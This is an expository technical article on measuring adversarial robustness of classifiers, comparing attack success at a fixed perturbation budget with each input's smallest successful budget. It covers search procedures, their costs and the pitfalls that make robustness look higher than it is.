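# Measuring robustness by the smallest successful perturbation budget, compared with attack success at a fixed budget

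## What do the smallest successful budget and the success rate at one budget each measure?

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. In the best-studied cases, the attacker changes the pixel values of a picture by amounts too small for a person to notice, and an image classifier, a model that sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes, puts it in the wrong class. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. In one demonstration, they altered photographs that a network had classified correctly so that it labelled every one an ostrich.

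Adversarial robustness is a model's ability to keep giving the right output under changes of this kind. Ordinary testing measures it poorly. If a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the failure, but someone who deliberately looks for it may well find it (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*).

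Researchers report robustness in two main ways. In the first, they fix a limit on the size of the change, called the perturbation budget and written ε (epsilon), and attack every input in a test set within that limit. The attack success rate is the share of inputs on which the attack succeeds, and robust accuracy is the share that the model still classifies correctly. In the second, they find the smallest budget at which an attack succeeds on each input, called that input's minimal epsilon.

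### Size, access and goal

Both measures need a definition of size, and a norm supplies one. Four norms are common:

- l∞ is the largest change to any single pixel value.
- l2 is the Euclidean length of the change, the square root of the sum of squares.
- l1 is the sum of the absolute changes.
- l0 is the number of values, or in some papers of pixels, that differ at all.

For images, the l∞ budget usually comes in steps of 1/255 because a standard pixel value has 256 levels. A budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change every value in the picture at once by up to eight levels. An l2 budget of 0.5 is a different kind of quantity and cannot be placed on the same scale. The l∞ scale has a natural upper limit at one half, where the attacker can turn any picture plain grey and so, as Carlini and colleagues note, no classifier can do better than guess.

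Perturbations are restricted to small changes on the assumption that these don't change the true class. For example, a slightly altered image of a cat is still an image of a cat. Serban, Poll and Visser (2018), in *Adversarial Examples*, think the security argument for this restriction is weaker than many papers suggest, because often no human is watching the input. They find the restriction better motivated when the concern is robustness to things like sensor wear.

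Most evaluations give the attacker white-box access, meaning full knowledge of the model and its parameters. The attacker can then compute gradients, which give the direction to change each pixel. With black-box access, the attacker can only submit inputs and observe the outputs.

An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong output, while a targeted attack must produce one output chosen in advance. An image's untargeted minimal epsilon is therefore the smallest of its targeted minimal epsilons across all the wrong classes.

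### Two optimisation problems

Let x be the input, y its correct label, f the model, δ the change, and L a loss, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from y. A fixed-budget attack tries to solve

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

A minimum-norm attack tries to solve

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to f(x + δ) ≠ y.

In both problems, x + δ must remain a valid image. For a targeted attack with target t, the loss in the first problem changes to reward t, and the condition in the second becomes f(x + δ) = t. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), which compares more than a hundred attack implementations, sorts gradient-based attacks into these two families.

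The first problem limits the size of the perturbation and maximizes the loss within that limit. The second minimizes the size of the perturbation, provided that the label changes. The loss in the first problem is a stand-in for misclassification, used because it can be increased by following gradients. When that attack finishes, the evaluator checks the label and records success or failure. The second problem instead gives a distance, which is the size of the perturbation that changed the label.

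Nobody can solve either problem exactly for networks of realistic size. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) note in *RobustBench* that computing exact robust accuracy under an l_p limit is NP-hard even for single-layer networks. Evaluators instead run an attack, which may miss perturbations that would succeed. A miss lowers the success rate and raises the reported minimal epsilon, so a weak attack makes the model look more robust than it is under either measure. The true minimal epsilon is a property of the model and the input, but the value an evaluator finds also depends on the attack.

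The usual fixed-budget attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), in the form that *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made popular. It starts from a random point within the budget around the original image. At each step it computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels and moves every pixel value by a fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss. It then moves any value that is more than ε from the original back to the edge of the allowed range. After a set number of steps, the evaluator checks the predicted label and may restart from another random point if the attack has failed. The measured accuracy depends a good deal on how much computation the attack uses. Mądry and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and attacked it with a budget of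 8/255. Its accuracy was 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% under a single large gradient step, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty.

### From minimal budgets to the success rate

The two measures are tied together by a simple fact about nested sets. The changes that a budget of 5/255 permits are all permitted at 8/255 too. If the smallest successful change to an image has size 5/255, then every budget from 5/255 upwards contains a successful change and no budget below it does. An ideal attack at budget ε therefore succeeds on an image exactly when the image's minimal epsilon is at most ε. Counting over the test set gives

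success rate at ε = share of inputs whose minimal epsilon is ≤ ε.

The success rate as a function of the budget ε is the cumulative distribution of minimal epsilon. Robust accuracy is one minus the success rate. Plotting either one against the budget gives the robustness curve, which Cinà and colleagues call a security evaluation curve.

Take ten images, all of which the model classifies correctly before any attack. Suppose their minimal values, in units of 1/255, are 1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 7, 9, 12, 14 and 20. Six of the ten are at most 8, so the success rate at 8/255 is 60%. The same list gives the rate at any other budget:

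| Budget (in 1/255) | 2 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 20% | 30% | 60% | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| Robust accuracy | 80% | 70% | 40% | 20% | 10% | 0% |

The median of the ten values is 6.5/255, halfway between the fifth and the sixth. Half the attacks succeed at this budget, so the median can be read from the curve of success rate against budget by starting at a success rate of one half and finding the budget, instead of starting at a budget and finding the success rate.

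The mean is 7.9/255, which equals the area under the robust-accuracy curve. Each image contributes to robust accuracy from zero up to its own minimal value, so the area is the sum of the minimal values divided by ten. Cinà and colleagues use this area to compare attacks across all budgets at once. A single image that withstands attack up to a very large budget raises the mean without changing the median.

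The success rate at one budget does not determine each input's smallest successful budget. For ten inputs, a rate of 60% at 8/255 means only that six of these budgets are at or below 8/255 and four are above it.

An evaluation can either assign a minimal epsilon of zero to images the model misclassifies without any attack, so that the curve starts at the model's ordinary accuracy, or leave those images out. If the test set held two such images besides the ten above, assigning them zero would make the success rate at 8/255 eight in twelve, or 67%, and the median minimal epsilon 5.5/255. Carlini and colleagues note that papers differ on whether the original input has to be classified correctly, so a reader comparing two success rates should check which images each denominator includes.

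Because of this identity, an evaluator who has the minimal values can sort them to get the whole curve of success rate against budget, as Carlini and colleagues suggest. With only a fixed-budget attack, the evaluator must run it again for every point on the curve or search for each image's threshold separately. The identity is exact for true minimal values, but real attacks can break it because a new run at a larger budget may miss a perturbation that an earlier run found at a smaller one.

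### Frequency and severity

Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, proposed an early pair of measures that takes something from each approach. They call the l∞ minimal epsilon of an input its pointwise robustness, ρ. From it they derive two statistics at a chosen budget ε:

- Adversarial frequency is the probability that ρ ≤ ε. It is the success rate of an ideal attack under another name.
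- Adversarial severity is the mean of ρ over those inputs for which ρ ≤ ε.

For the ten images at 8/255, the frequency is 60% and the severity is 4/255, the mean of 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 and 7 (each over 255). A lower mean is worse, because smaller perturbations fool the model, and Bastani and colleagues use "high" severity to mean a low value.

They set ε at 20/255 and tested, among others, a CIFAR-10 network with 91.31% accuracy on clean images. The method found an adversarial example within ε for 61.5% of the test images (the frequency), and the nearest one it found for those images was on average 2.82/255 away (the severity). After they retrained the network on adversarial examples, the frequency fell only to 59.6%, while the severity rose to 3.88/255. The frequency alone shows almost no change, but the images that still failed needed on average over a third more distortion.

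Bastani and colleagues treat frequency as the more important of the two and use severity to separate models whose frequencies are close. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) repeats that advice. One possible reason to follow it is that severity can appear to get worse when a defence improves robustness. Suppose that, among the ten images, a defence moves the two at 6/255 and 7/255 beyond 8/255 and changes nothing else. The frequency at 8/255 correctly drops from 60% to 40%. The severity also drops, from 4/255 to 2.75/255, because the average no longer includes its two largest values. This looks like a loss of robustness, although no image has become easier to attack.

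### How fixed limits became the convention

The field began by measuring distances. Szegedy and colleagues posed the targeted minimum-norm problem in l2 and solved it approximately, using a general-purpose optimiser that traded the size of the change against the loss. Their tables for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, give the average distortion needed to reduce a model's accuracy on the training images to zero. For one small two-layer network this was 0.058 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, while random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 caused no errors. For a heavily regularised linear classifier it was 0.14, though that model misclassified a fifth of the test digits even without an attack. Because the attack always succeeded, the success rate would have been 100% for every model, and only the distances distinguished them.

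Such searches were slow. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) reports that training on these examples had not yet been practical because the optimisation took too much computation. The fast gradient sign method needs less because it computes just one gradient and moves every pixel by exactly ε in the direction of the gradient's sign. Bastani and colleagues tried the method and found that it cannot yield a severity, because all its adversarial examples have size ε.

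Mądry and colleagues then trained models against a fixed budget ε, choosing parameters to keep the loss low under the worst change within that budget and using PGD to search for that change. It is natural to test a model trained to withstand 8/255 at 8/255, and their main CIFAR-10 results use that budget, although they also plotted accuracy at others.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard that Croce and colleagues launched in 2020, set standard budgets of 8/255 in l∞ and 0.5 in l2 for CIFAR-10, and 4/255 in l∞ for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Croce and colleagues took these limits from earlier papers, which had chosen them so that no perturbation within the budget should change an image's true label. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021), a critique of the benchmark, described CIFAR-10 at 8/255 as its most commonly reported task.

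The leaderboard's standard test is AutoAttack, from Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. They had found that PGD often overstated robustness because of its fixed step size and its usual loss function. AutoAttack runs four attacks in turn, each on the images that survived the ones before:

- two versions of PGD that halve their own step size when progress stalls, each with a different loss;
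- FAB, a minimum-norm attack;
- Square Attack, which is black-box and needs no gradients.

FAB looks for the smallest successful change, and it can be used in a fixed-budget test by counting a success whenever the change it finds fits within ε. Croce and Hein ran an ensemble that includes FAB on over 50 published models. A version using slightly more computation gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for all but one model. Even the standard version gave a figure more than ten percentage points lower for 13 models.

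In April 2026, the top CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench at a budget of 8/255 had a clean accuracy of 93.68% and a robust accuracy of 73.71%. About 6% of the test images have a minimal epsilon of zero, because the model misclassifies them without any perturbation. Another 20% have a minimal epsilon above zero but no higher than 8/255. For the remaining 74%, no attack tried so far has succeeded within that budget. The bottom entry in the same table is a network with ordinary training. It has 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.0% robust accuracy, so every image it classifies correctly has a minimal epsilon of at most 8/255.

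## How do a coarse sweep and binary refinement find the smallest budget?

A fixed-budget attack such as PGD tests only one budget per run. To find an image's minimal epsilon, an evaluator runs the attack at several budgets and uses each result to choose the next budget.

The usual search has two stages. A coarse sweep tries a few widely spaced budgets until the attack succeeds. This gives a bracket between a lower budget where the attack failed and a higher one where it succeeded. Binary refinement, or bisection, then tests the midpoint of the bracket, keeps the half in which failure turns into success, and repeats.

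### The procedure

For one image under the l∞ norm, with budgets in units of 1/255, the search runs as follows:

1. Choose the norm, the target label (or any wrong label), the test for success, the largest budget worth trying (the ceiling) and the bracket width at which to stop (the tolerance).
2. Apply the success test to the unaltered image. If it passes, return 0.
3. Run the attack at a budget of 1.
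4. After a failure, make that budget the lower end of the bracket, double it and run the attack again. If the attack fails at the ceiling, stop and record that it found no success up to there.
5. At the first success, make that budget the upper end and save the altered image.
6. While the bracket is wider than the tolerance, run the attack at the midpoint. Lower the upper end after a success and raise the lower end after a failure.
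7. Return the upper end, the altered image that succeeded there, and the measured size of the change.

The search returns the upper end because the attack found an image within that budget that fools the model, and this remains true even if the search went wrong elsewhere. The result at the lower end shows only that this attack, with these settings, found no such image there.

The measured size matters because an attack may not use its whole budget. If a run at 24 returns an image in which no pixel value moved by more than 23, the upper end of the search interval can drop to 23 without another run. This reduction tends to be small for PGD in l∞, where the steps push many pixel values to the edge of the permitted range.

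Bisection also assumes that if an attack succeeds at one budget, it would also succeed at any larger one. Real attacks don't always behave this way, though an ideal attack would.

### A worked case

Suppose the attack on an image succeeds at 22/255 and above and fails at every smaller multiple of 1/255. The ceiling is 32/255 and the tolerance is 1/255.

| Run | Budget (in 1/255) | Result | Bracket afterwards |
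|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | failure | above 1 |
| 2 | 2 | failure | above 2 |
| 3 | 4 | failure | above 4 |
| 4 | 8 | failure | above 8 |
| 5 | 16 | failure | above 16 |
| 6 | 32 | success | 16 to 32 |
| 7 | 24 | success | 16 to 24 |
| 8 | 20 | failure | 20 to 24 |
| 9 | 22 | success | 20 to 22 |
| 10 | 21 | failure | 21 to 22 |

The answer is 22/255 after ten runs. A sweep that went up one level at a time would have needed 22.

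### What the search costs

Let k be the smallest whole number of levels at which the attack succeeds, with k at least 2, and let m be log₂ k rounded up. The sweep tests 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 2^m, which takes m + 1 runs. The bracket then stretches from 2^(m−1) to 2^m. Each bisection halves it, so m − 1 more runs bring it down to a width of one level. The total is

(m + 1) + (m − 1) = 2m runs.

For k = 22, m is 5 and the total is 10. In general, narrowing a bracket of width w to a tolerance τ takes log₂(w/τ) bisections, rounded up, so halving the tolerance adds one run.

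Evaluators could also skip the sweep, test the ceiling first and bisect everything below it. With a ceiling of 32 the three methods compare like this:

| Smallest successful budget (in 1/255) | Doubling, then bisection | One level at a time | Ceiling first, then bisection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 run | 1 run | 6 runs |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 3–4 | 4 | 3–4 | 6 |
| 5–8 | 6 | 5–8 | 6 |
| 9–16 | 8 | 9–16 | 6 |
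| 17–32 | 10 | 17–32 | 6 |
| none up to 32 | 6 | 32 | 1 |

Doubling works well when most images are fragile, as with an undefended network. Testing the ceiling first is better when many images survive the attack there, because each of those images then needs only one run. The level-by-level sweep saves at most one run compared with doubling, and it needs many more runs when thresholds are large.

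For the ten images with minimal values of 1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 7, 9, 12, 14 and 20, doubling and bisection take 59 runs, the level-by-level sweep takes 79, and starting from the ceiling takes 60. A single fixed-budget test at 8/255 takes ten. Finding every threshold to the nearest level by doubling and bisection therefore takes about as many runs as measuring the success rate at six budgets.

The number of runs is only half of the cost, because runs differ in length. Each PGD step needs a forward pass, which computes the model's output, and a backward pass, which computes the gradient. A last forward pass checks the result. A run of K steps thus uses K + 1 forward and K backward passes, and a search of N runs with R random starts each uses at most

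N × R × (K + 1) forward and N × R × K backward passes.

With 100 steps and one start, the search for 22/255 takes up to 1,010 forward and 1,000 backward passes. Stopping a run as soon as it succeeds can shorten only three of the ten runs in the worked case, because the other seven fail and use all 100 steps.

In AttackBench, Cinà and colleagues allow each attack 2,000 passes per image, counting forward and backward passes together, and divide them among ten runs. For PGD on CIFAR-10 they record 1,000 forward and 990 backward passes, which is what ten runs of 99 steps would use. Under a cap like this, adding runs makes each run shorter, and shorter runs miss more adversarial examples, as the PGD results of Mądry and colleagues showed. A search with many short runs can therefore give a precise threshold that is too high.

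### Choosing the settings

A doubling grid works well when the evaluator doesn't know the scale of the smallest successful budget. It gets from 1/255 to 128/255 in eight tests, and wherever it stops, the upper end of the interval left to search is at most twice the lower end. An evenly spaced grid makes more sense over a short range, or when the evaluator wants the success rate at each budget anyway.

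The smallest useful grid step is 1/255 if the attacker has to supply an ordinary 8-bit image file. Such a file stores only whole levels, so a change of less than half a level disappears when the software rounds it. Attacks work with continuous values, and rounding can undo a success, so the evaluator should round the altered image and then repeat the success test. A model that accepts continuous pixel values has no such minimum step. The l2 norm has no obvious unit either, so the evaluator has to choose a tolerance by deciding how much computation the extra precision is worth.

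#### Step size

The step size should scale with the budget. Suppose PGD takes ten steps of 2/255 from the original image. At a budget of 1/255, every step overshoots the budget and the projection cuts it back to the edge, so the attack can hardly make fine adjustments. At a budget of 32/255, the ten steps together cover only 20/255, so the attack never reaches the edge, and a failure shows only that it found nothing within 20/255.

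Keeping the ratio of step size to budget constant avoids this. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), a study of how PGD moves during an attack, uses a step size of ε/4 and describes that as common practice. At that size, its 20 steps can cover five times the budget. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026) runs the attack with step sizes of both ε/4 and ε/10 and keeps the more damaging result. The smaller step suits a fine search, while the larger one crosses the permitted range faster. Trying both removes some of the guesswork in choosing a step size but doubles the computation.

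#### Restarts

Bisection cannot correct a missed success, because the miss raises the lower end of the range and the search never tests below it again. If the run at 24 in the worked case had failed by chance, the search would have succeeded at 28, 26 and 25 and returned 25/255 instead of 22/255. It would still have used ten runs, and the output would have shown no sign of the error.

Restarting from other random points lowers this risk, since one success among the restarts is enough. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* uses three restarts in its robustness tests and keeps the worst case for each example. In *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, the ranking of 20 encoders on a PGD-based measure barely changed between one restart and five, with a rank correlation above 0.97. This suggests that one restart may be enough for ranking models, but it is much weaker evidence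 about the threshold of a single image, which one lucky restart can change. To save compute, it is reasonable to start with one attempt per budget and add restarts only where it fails, especially during the bisection.

#### Reusing earlier solutions

Each run can start from the change found in the previous run. If the budget goes up, the attack can continue directly from that change, since anything that fits within 8/255 also fits within 16/255. When the budget goes down, the evaluator has to shrink the change to fit the new limit.

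Shrinking a perturbation to fit a smaller budget may make it less effective. *Beyond Random Starts* (2026) trains a network at a budget of 16/255 to generate perturbations against vision-language models, which take an image and text and produce text. Neither scaling the perturbations down to 8/255 nor clipping them at 8/255 preserved their effectiveness, though a generator trained at 8/255 did about as well as a rival attack (22.1% success against 22.5%). The evaluator can therefore start the next run from a shrunken solution, but can't count it as a success without testing it. A few fresh random starts also make sense, since a chain of runs that all continue from one solution may stay stuck near it.

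#### Batches

A graphics processor runs the attack on many images at once, but images in the same batch have different thresholds, so each needs its own bracket, budget and step size. If they shared one budget, a single image that is hard to attack would keep the budget doubling for the whole batch. The program therefore stores the budgets as a list with one entry per image and updates each entry separately after each run. The batch is finished when its widest bracket is narrower than the tolerance.

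#### Censored examples

For some images, the attack fails at every budget up to the ceiling of 32. Statisticians call such observations censored, because the evaluator knows only that the attack found nothing up to that point. The accurate entry for such an image is "above 32", which is hard to include in an average.

With a ceiling of 8/255, the search on the same ten images finds values of 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 and 7 (in units of 1/255), and the other four images are censored. Leaving those four out gives a mean of 4/255, when the true mean is 7.9/255. Entering them as 8 gives 5.6/255, which is still too low but is a valid lower bound if the six values found are exact. The median is 6.5/255 with or without the ceiling, because more than half of the images have known values. An evaluation with many censored images should therefore report their share and prefer the median, or raise the ceiling.

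### How existing tools run the search

AttackBench uses the two-stage search for all its fixed-budget attacks. It starts with a budget of 1/255 for l∞, 1 for l2, 10 for l1 and 100 for l0. It doubles the budget after each failure and halves it after each success, until it has one budget that fails and a larger one that succeeds. It then uses the rest of its ten runs to bisect the interval between them.

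With the number of runs fixed at ten, precision varies between images. For a threshold near 22/255, the sweep takes six runs to find the bracket, and the other four narrow it to one level. For a threshold near 3/255, the sweep takes three runs, and the other seven narrow the bracket to 1/64 of a level. For a threshold near 100/255, the sweep takes eight runs, and the final bracket is 16 levels wide. The lower precision at large thresholds matters little where most thresholds are small. Cinà and colleagues also record the best adversarial image found at any step of an attack, because some implementations return only the last one, which may be worse.

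Older versions of Foolbox, an open-source library of attacks, include the search in PGD itself. According to Foolbox's *Gradient-based attacks*, it searches over the budget and the step size together, keeping their ratio constant. By default it starts from a budget of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1 and makes 20 binary-search steps of up to 40 iterations each, for at most 800 gradient steps. Twenty halvings give more precision than an 8-bit image can use, since seven halvings of 0.3 already give less than 1/255. The default distance is the mean squared difference even for the l∞ attack, so a user who wants the smallest l∞ budget has to change it. In the current version of Foolbox, the l2 form of PGD sets its step size as a fraction of the budget, 0.025 by default over 50 steps.

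The older library treats the fast gradient sign method differently. It tries up to 1,000 evenly spaced sizes, each larger than the last by about a quarter of 1/255, and stops at the first success. A sweep this fine would be impractical for PGD, but the fast gradient sign method moves along one fixed direction, so each further size takes only a forward pass. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) makes a similar distinction when it computes curves of success rate against budget. For the gradient sign method, it sweeps along the line and then bisects. For iterative attacks, it bisects the budget, with 20 iterations at each budget when the attacker has white-box access.

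#### Sweeps without refinement

Many evaluations stop after the sweep. *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception* (2026) attacks vision-language models to make them misdescribe images. It tests budgets of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16/255, with a fixed step of 0.5/255 and at most 500 steps. If an attack fails at 8/255 and succeeds at 16/255, its threshold could be anywhere in between. Three more runs would find it to the nearest 1/255, but they could take 1,500 more steps per image and would add little if the question is only whether 4/255 is enough. Using a fixed step is a weaker choice than stopping after the sweep. The step is half of the smallest budget and a thirty-second of the largest, so the attack searches much more crudely at 1/255 than at 16/255.

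Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, test every whole-number level from 1/255 to 8/255, so they need no refinement for results at that resolution. Their canaries are deliberately mislabeled training images. Once the model has learned a canary's wrong label, they run a 20-step targeted PGD attack toward the correct one. The smallest budget at which the attack succeeds is the canary's first recovery radius. In a network trained with the method of Mądry and colleagues, with canaries making up 1% of the training set, the attack recovered the correct label for 61.13% of the learned canaries at budgets up to 4/255 and for 91.10% at budgets up to 8/255.

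Jung and Szyller twice moved the canaries closer to the boundary between the two labels and retrained the network with TRADES, another training method meant to make networks robust. The mean recovery radius then fell from 5.28/255 to 4.27/255. A whole-level grid rounds each radius up by less than one level, but this affects both means, so rounding probably explains little of the difference. In their chart of first successful budgets, a separate bar marked "> 8" shows the censored examples.

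#### One threshold for a whole dataset

The search can also cover a whole set of images. Mummadi, Brox and Metzen (2018), in *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training*, study universal perturbations, where the attacker must add the same change to every image. Thresholds for individual images don't help here, because a change that fools one image at 5/255 may do nothing to the next. They therefore look for the smallest budget at which one shared change makes the model misclassify a given share of the images, 75% in their classification experiments.

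They skip the sweep and bisect the whole range from 0 to 255 ten times, which narrows the budget to an interval a quarter of a level wide. The step size shrinks during each run, but they scale it so that the steps always add up to the same multiple of the budget, which is four for CIFAR-10. Each CIFAR-10 run takes 200 steps on batches of 16 images from a pool of 5,000, and they test success on 512 other images. Finding one smallest budget takes ten runs, or 32,000 forward and backward passes, about as many as AttackBench allows PGD for 32 images.

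Mummadi and colleagues found a smallest successful budget of 14.9/255 for an undefended CIFAR-10 network and 22.7/255 for one trained with their defence, with no loss of ordinary accuracy. They treat these values as upper bounds, since a stronger attack might succeed with a smaller budget. Starting their search at the middle of the range took no extra tests, because bisection from 255 and doubling from 1 both need five to place 14.9 between roughly 8 and 16.

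#### Shrinking the budget from above

Targeted attacks on speech recognition are harder than attacks on image labels because they must produce an entire phrase. Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, count a success only if the system's transcript matches the chosen phrase letter for letter. If a search began with tiny budgets, most of its attempts would fail.

The search starts with a high limit on the loudness of the added sound. Each time the optimiser finds a solution, the search lowers the limit and resumes from that solution, stopping when the optimiser finds no more. Each reduction therefore requires only a small change to the previous solution. One example took about an hour on a single graphics processor, with at most 5,000 iterations. Several independent runs of the same length would have taken several times as long.

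Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded for every pair of recording and phrase they tried. The added sound was on average 31 decibels quieter than the original, so its peak was just under 3% of the recording's peak. However, the search had stalled above the true minimum. When they continued from these solutions with a better loss function, the added sound became 38 decibels quieter than the original on average, less than half its earlier amplitude. These new examples were guaranteed to work only against a simpler way of turning the network's output into text.

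The size of each reduction limits the precision. *asr deepspeech examples.ipynb*, a demonstration of a later attack of this kind, sets the reduction factor to 0.8 and the interval between reductions to 20 iterations. Its 100 iterations for this stage allow about five reductions, which bring the limit down to roughly a third of its starting value. If the true threshold is lower than that, the search ends before reaching it. Even with enough iterations, the search can stop up to 25% above the threshold, and a few bisections between the last success and the first failure would remove most of that error.

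#### Searching along a line

When the attacker sees only the predicted label, there is no gradient to follow and PGD is not available. Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018), in *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack*, split the problem in two. For any direction θ away from the image x₀, they define

g(θ) = the smallest λ > 0 for which f(x₀ + λθ/‖θ‖) ≠ y₀,

where f is the model and y₀ the correct label. An inner search computes g(θ), the distance to the first wrong label in that direction. An outer search then changes the direction to make this distance smaller. The inner search is a sweep followed by bisection, but each test costs one query to the model instead of a whole attack.

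For a new direction, Cheng and colleagues move outward in small equal steps until the label changes, then bisect the last step. They choose starting directions that point at real images of another class, which guarantees that the label changes somewhere along the way. For a direction close to the previous one, they start from the previous distance and move in or out by 1% at a time until two consecutive distances give different labels, then bisect the interval between them.

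*batch_attack.py*, an implementation of the attack, starts each new direction at a distance of 1 and increases the distance by 5% at a time until the attack succeeds. In a targeted attack, it stops beyond 100 and returns infinity, which marks the example as censored but would make any mean that included it infinite. After a success, it tests 99 evenly spaced points between zero and the successful distance and takes the smallest distance that works. It then bisects the gap just below that point to a tolerance of 0.00001 and returns the upper end. When it handles many directions at once, each has its own bracket.

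Even quick tests add up because the outer search needs so many. Cheng and colleagues average over 20 random directions for each estimate of how to improve θ. At a distance of 1, narrowing a 1% bracket to the code's tolerance takes ten bisections, so a single estimate needs about 250 queries. On CIFAR-10, the attack reached an average l2 distance of 0.205 after about 41,000 queries per image and 0.145 after about 134,000. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2025) still describes this binary search as requiring many queries.

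*Sign-OPT* (2019) avoids many of these queries by estimating only whether the distance grows or shrinks in a nearby direction. One query can be enough, because if the label is still wrong at the old distance, the new direction is at least as good. Unfamiliar directions still need the sweep, since bisection alone works only within a small local region, according to a footnote in *Sign-OPT*.

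## Does a larger budget always make the attack succeed more often?

For an ideal attack, a larger budget never lowers the success rate, because it permits every change that a smaller one does. The relationship is therefore monotone, though the rate may stay the same if no image's minimal epsilon lies between the two budgets.

A real attack can succeed on an image at 8/255 but fail at 16/255. The result at 16/255 is a false failure, because the perturbation that succeeded at 8/255 is also allowed under the larger budget.

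Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, found that loosening a limit on the perturbation can make an attack succeed much less often. They fixed the total ℓ1 size of the change and varied a cap on how far any single pixel value may move. They attacked ViT-B/16, an ImageNet classifier, with APGD, the version of PGD in AutoAttack that adjusts its own step size. The attack succeeded on 78.75% of 800 images with a cap of 32/255 but on only 63.50% with no cap, although every change it had found under the cap was still allowed. The uncapped attack therefore failed on at least 122 images for which a successful change existed.

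### Why more room can hurt an attack

A larger budget changes both where the attack may search and how it searches. PGD draws its random start from the whole permitted range, so at 16/255 it can begin twice as far from the original image as at 8/255. If the step size scales with the budget, each step is also twice as long and may jump over a narrow region of successful changes. If the step size stays fixed, doubling the budget roughly doubles the number of steps needed, according to a rule of thumb from Carlini and colleagues.

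An attack can also find a successful image and then move away from it. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues found in *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) that the PGD code in four popular libraries returned the last image of a run even when only an earlier one had fooled the model. When they repeated the original evaluations of two published defences, this happened on 23% of the images for one and 33% for the other.

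#### Single-step attacks

A larger budget can make the fast gradient sign method succeed less often, because the method always uses the whole budget. In *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018) ran it as a targeted attack on 18 ImageNet classifiers. Its success rate stayed below 3% at every setting and fell as ε grew. An iterative version with only ten steps reached a high success rate on all 18.

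The likely reason is that a longer step relies on the gradient at the original image to predict the model's behaviour further from that image, where the prediction is less accurate. The untargeted success rate did not fall in the same way, probably because an attack that overshoots one wrong class may still land in another.

Training only on single-step examples can make this worse, because the network sometimes learns to resist changes of exactly the training size while staying vulnerable to smaller ones. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) found that this shift happens within roughly one pass through the training data. Afterwards, small changes fooled the network where larger ones in the same direction did not, which suggests that the network had formed a new boundary around the perturbed training points. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through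 Local Linearization* (2022) calls the result decision boundary distortion. The network does classify the more distant point correctly, but an ideal attack with the larger budget would still succeed by using the smaller change.

#### Saturated losses

*Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) attacked classifiers that decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a ballot. One of them, a ResNet-20 network, gave these robust accuracies under APGD with two different losses:

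| Budget (in 1/255) | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy loss | 16.8% | 30.4% | 64.7% | 64.7% | 64.5% | 64.4% |
| Score-difference loss | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With cross-entropy, the usual loss for PGD, the network appears to become more robust as the budget grows, because rounding makes some gradients zero. The gradient of this loss with respect to the model's raw scores is ỹ − y, where ỹ holds the predicted probabilities and y is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the other. For one filled-in mark with scores of 49.2 and −48.6, the probability of the wrong class was so small that it rounded to zero. This made ỹ equal to y and the gradient exactly zero, so the attack had no direction to follow. A similar mark with scores of 18.5 and −18.1 still gave a usable gradient.

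The other loss avoids the rounding because it uses the difference between the two raw scores. Random starts are a less reliable fix, since the gradient can become zero again after the first step. The ballot classifiers had no defence against attacks, so this problem can occur in ordinary models.

#### Noisy gradients and random models

Some defences transform each input at random before classifying it, so the gradient differs from one pass to the next. The same attack at the same budget can therefore succeed on one run and fail on the next. Pintor and colleagues re-evaluated one such defence, whose robust accuracy had been measured at 32%. When they averaged the loss over random samples, took more steps and kept the best image from each run, the accuracy fell to 0%.

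### What bisection returns after a false failure

Since bisection never corrects a false failure, the risk of error adds up over the runs. In the earlier search for a threshold of 22/255, three of the ten runs, at 32, 24 and 22, were at or above the threshold. Suppose that each run at or above the threshold fails wrongly 10% of the time, independently of the others. The chance of at least one false failure among the three is

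1 − 0.9³ = 27.1%.

The damage depends on where the first false failure occurs:

| First false failure (in 1/255) | Probability | Reported threshold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.9% | 22 |
| At 22 | 8.1% | 23 or 24 |
| At 24 | 9.0% | 25 to 32, usually 25 |
| At 32 | 10.0% | "above 32" |

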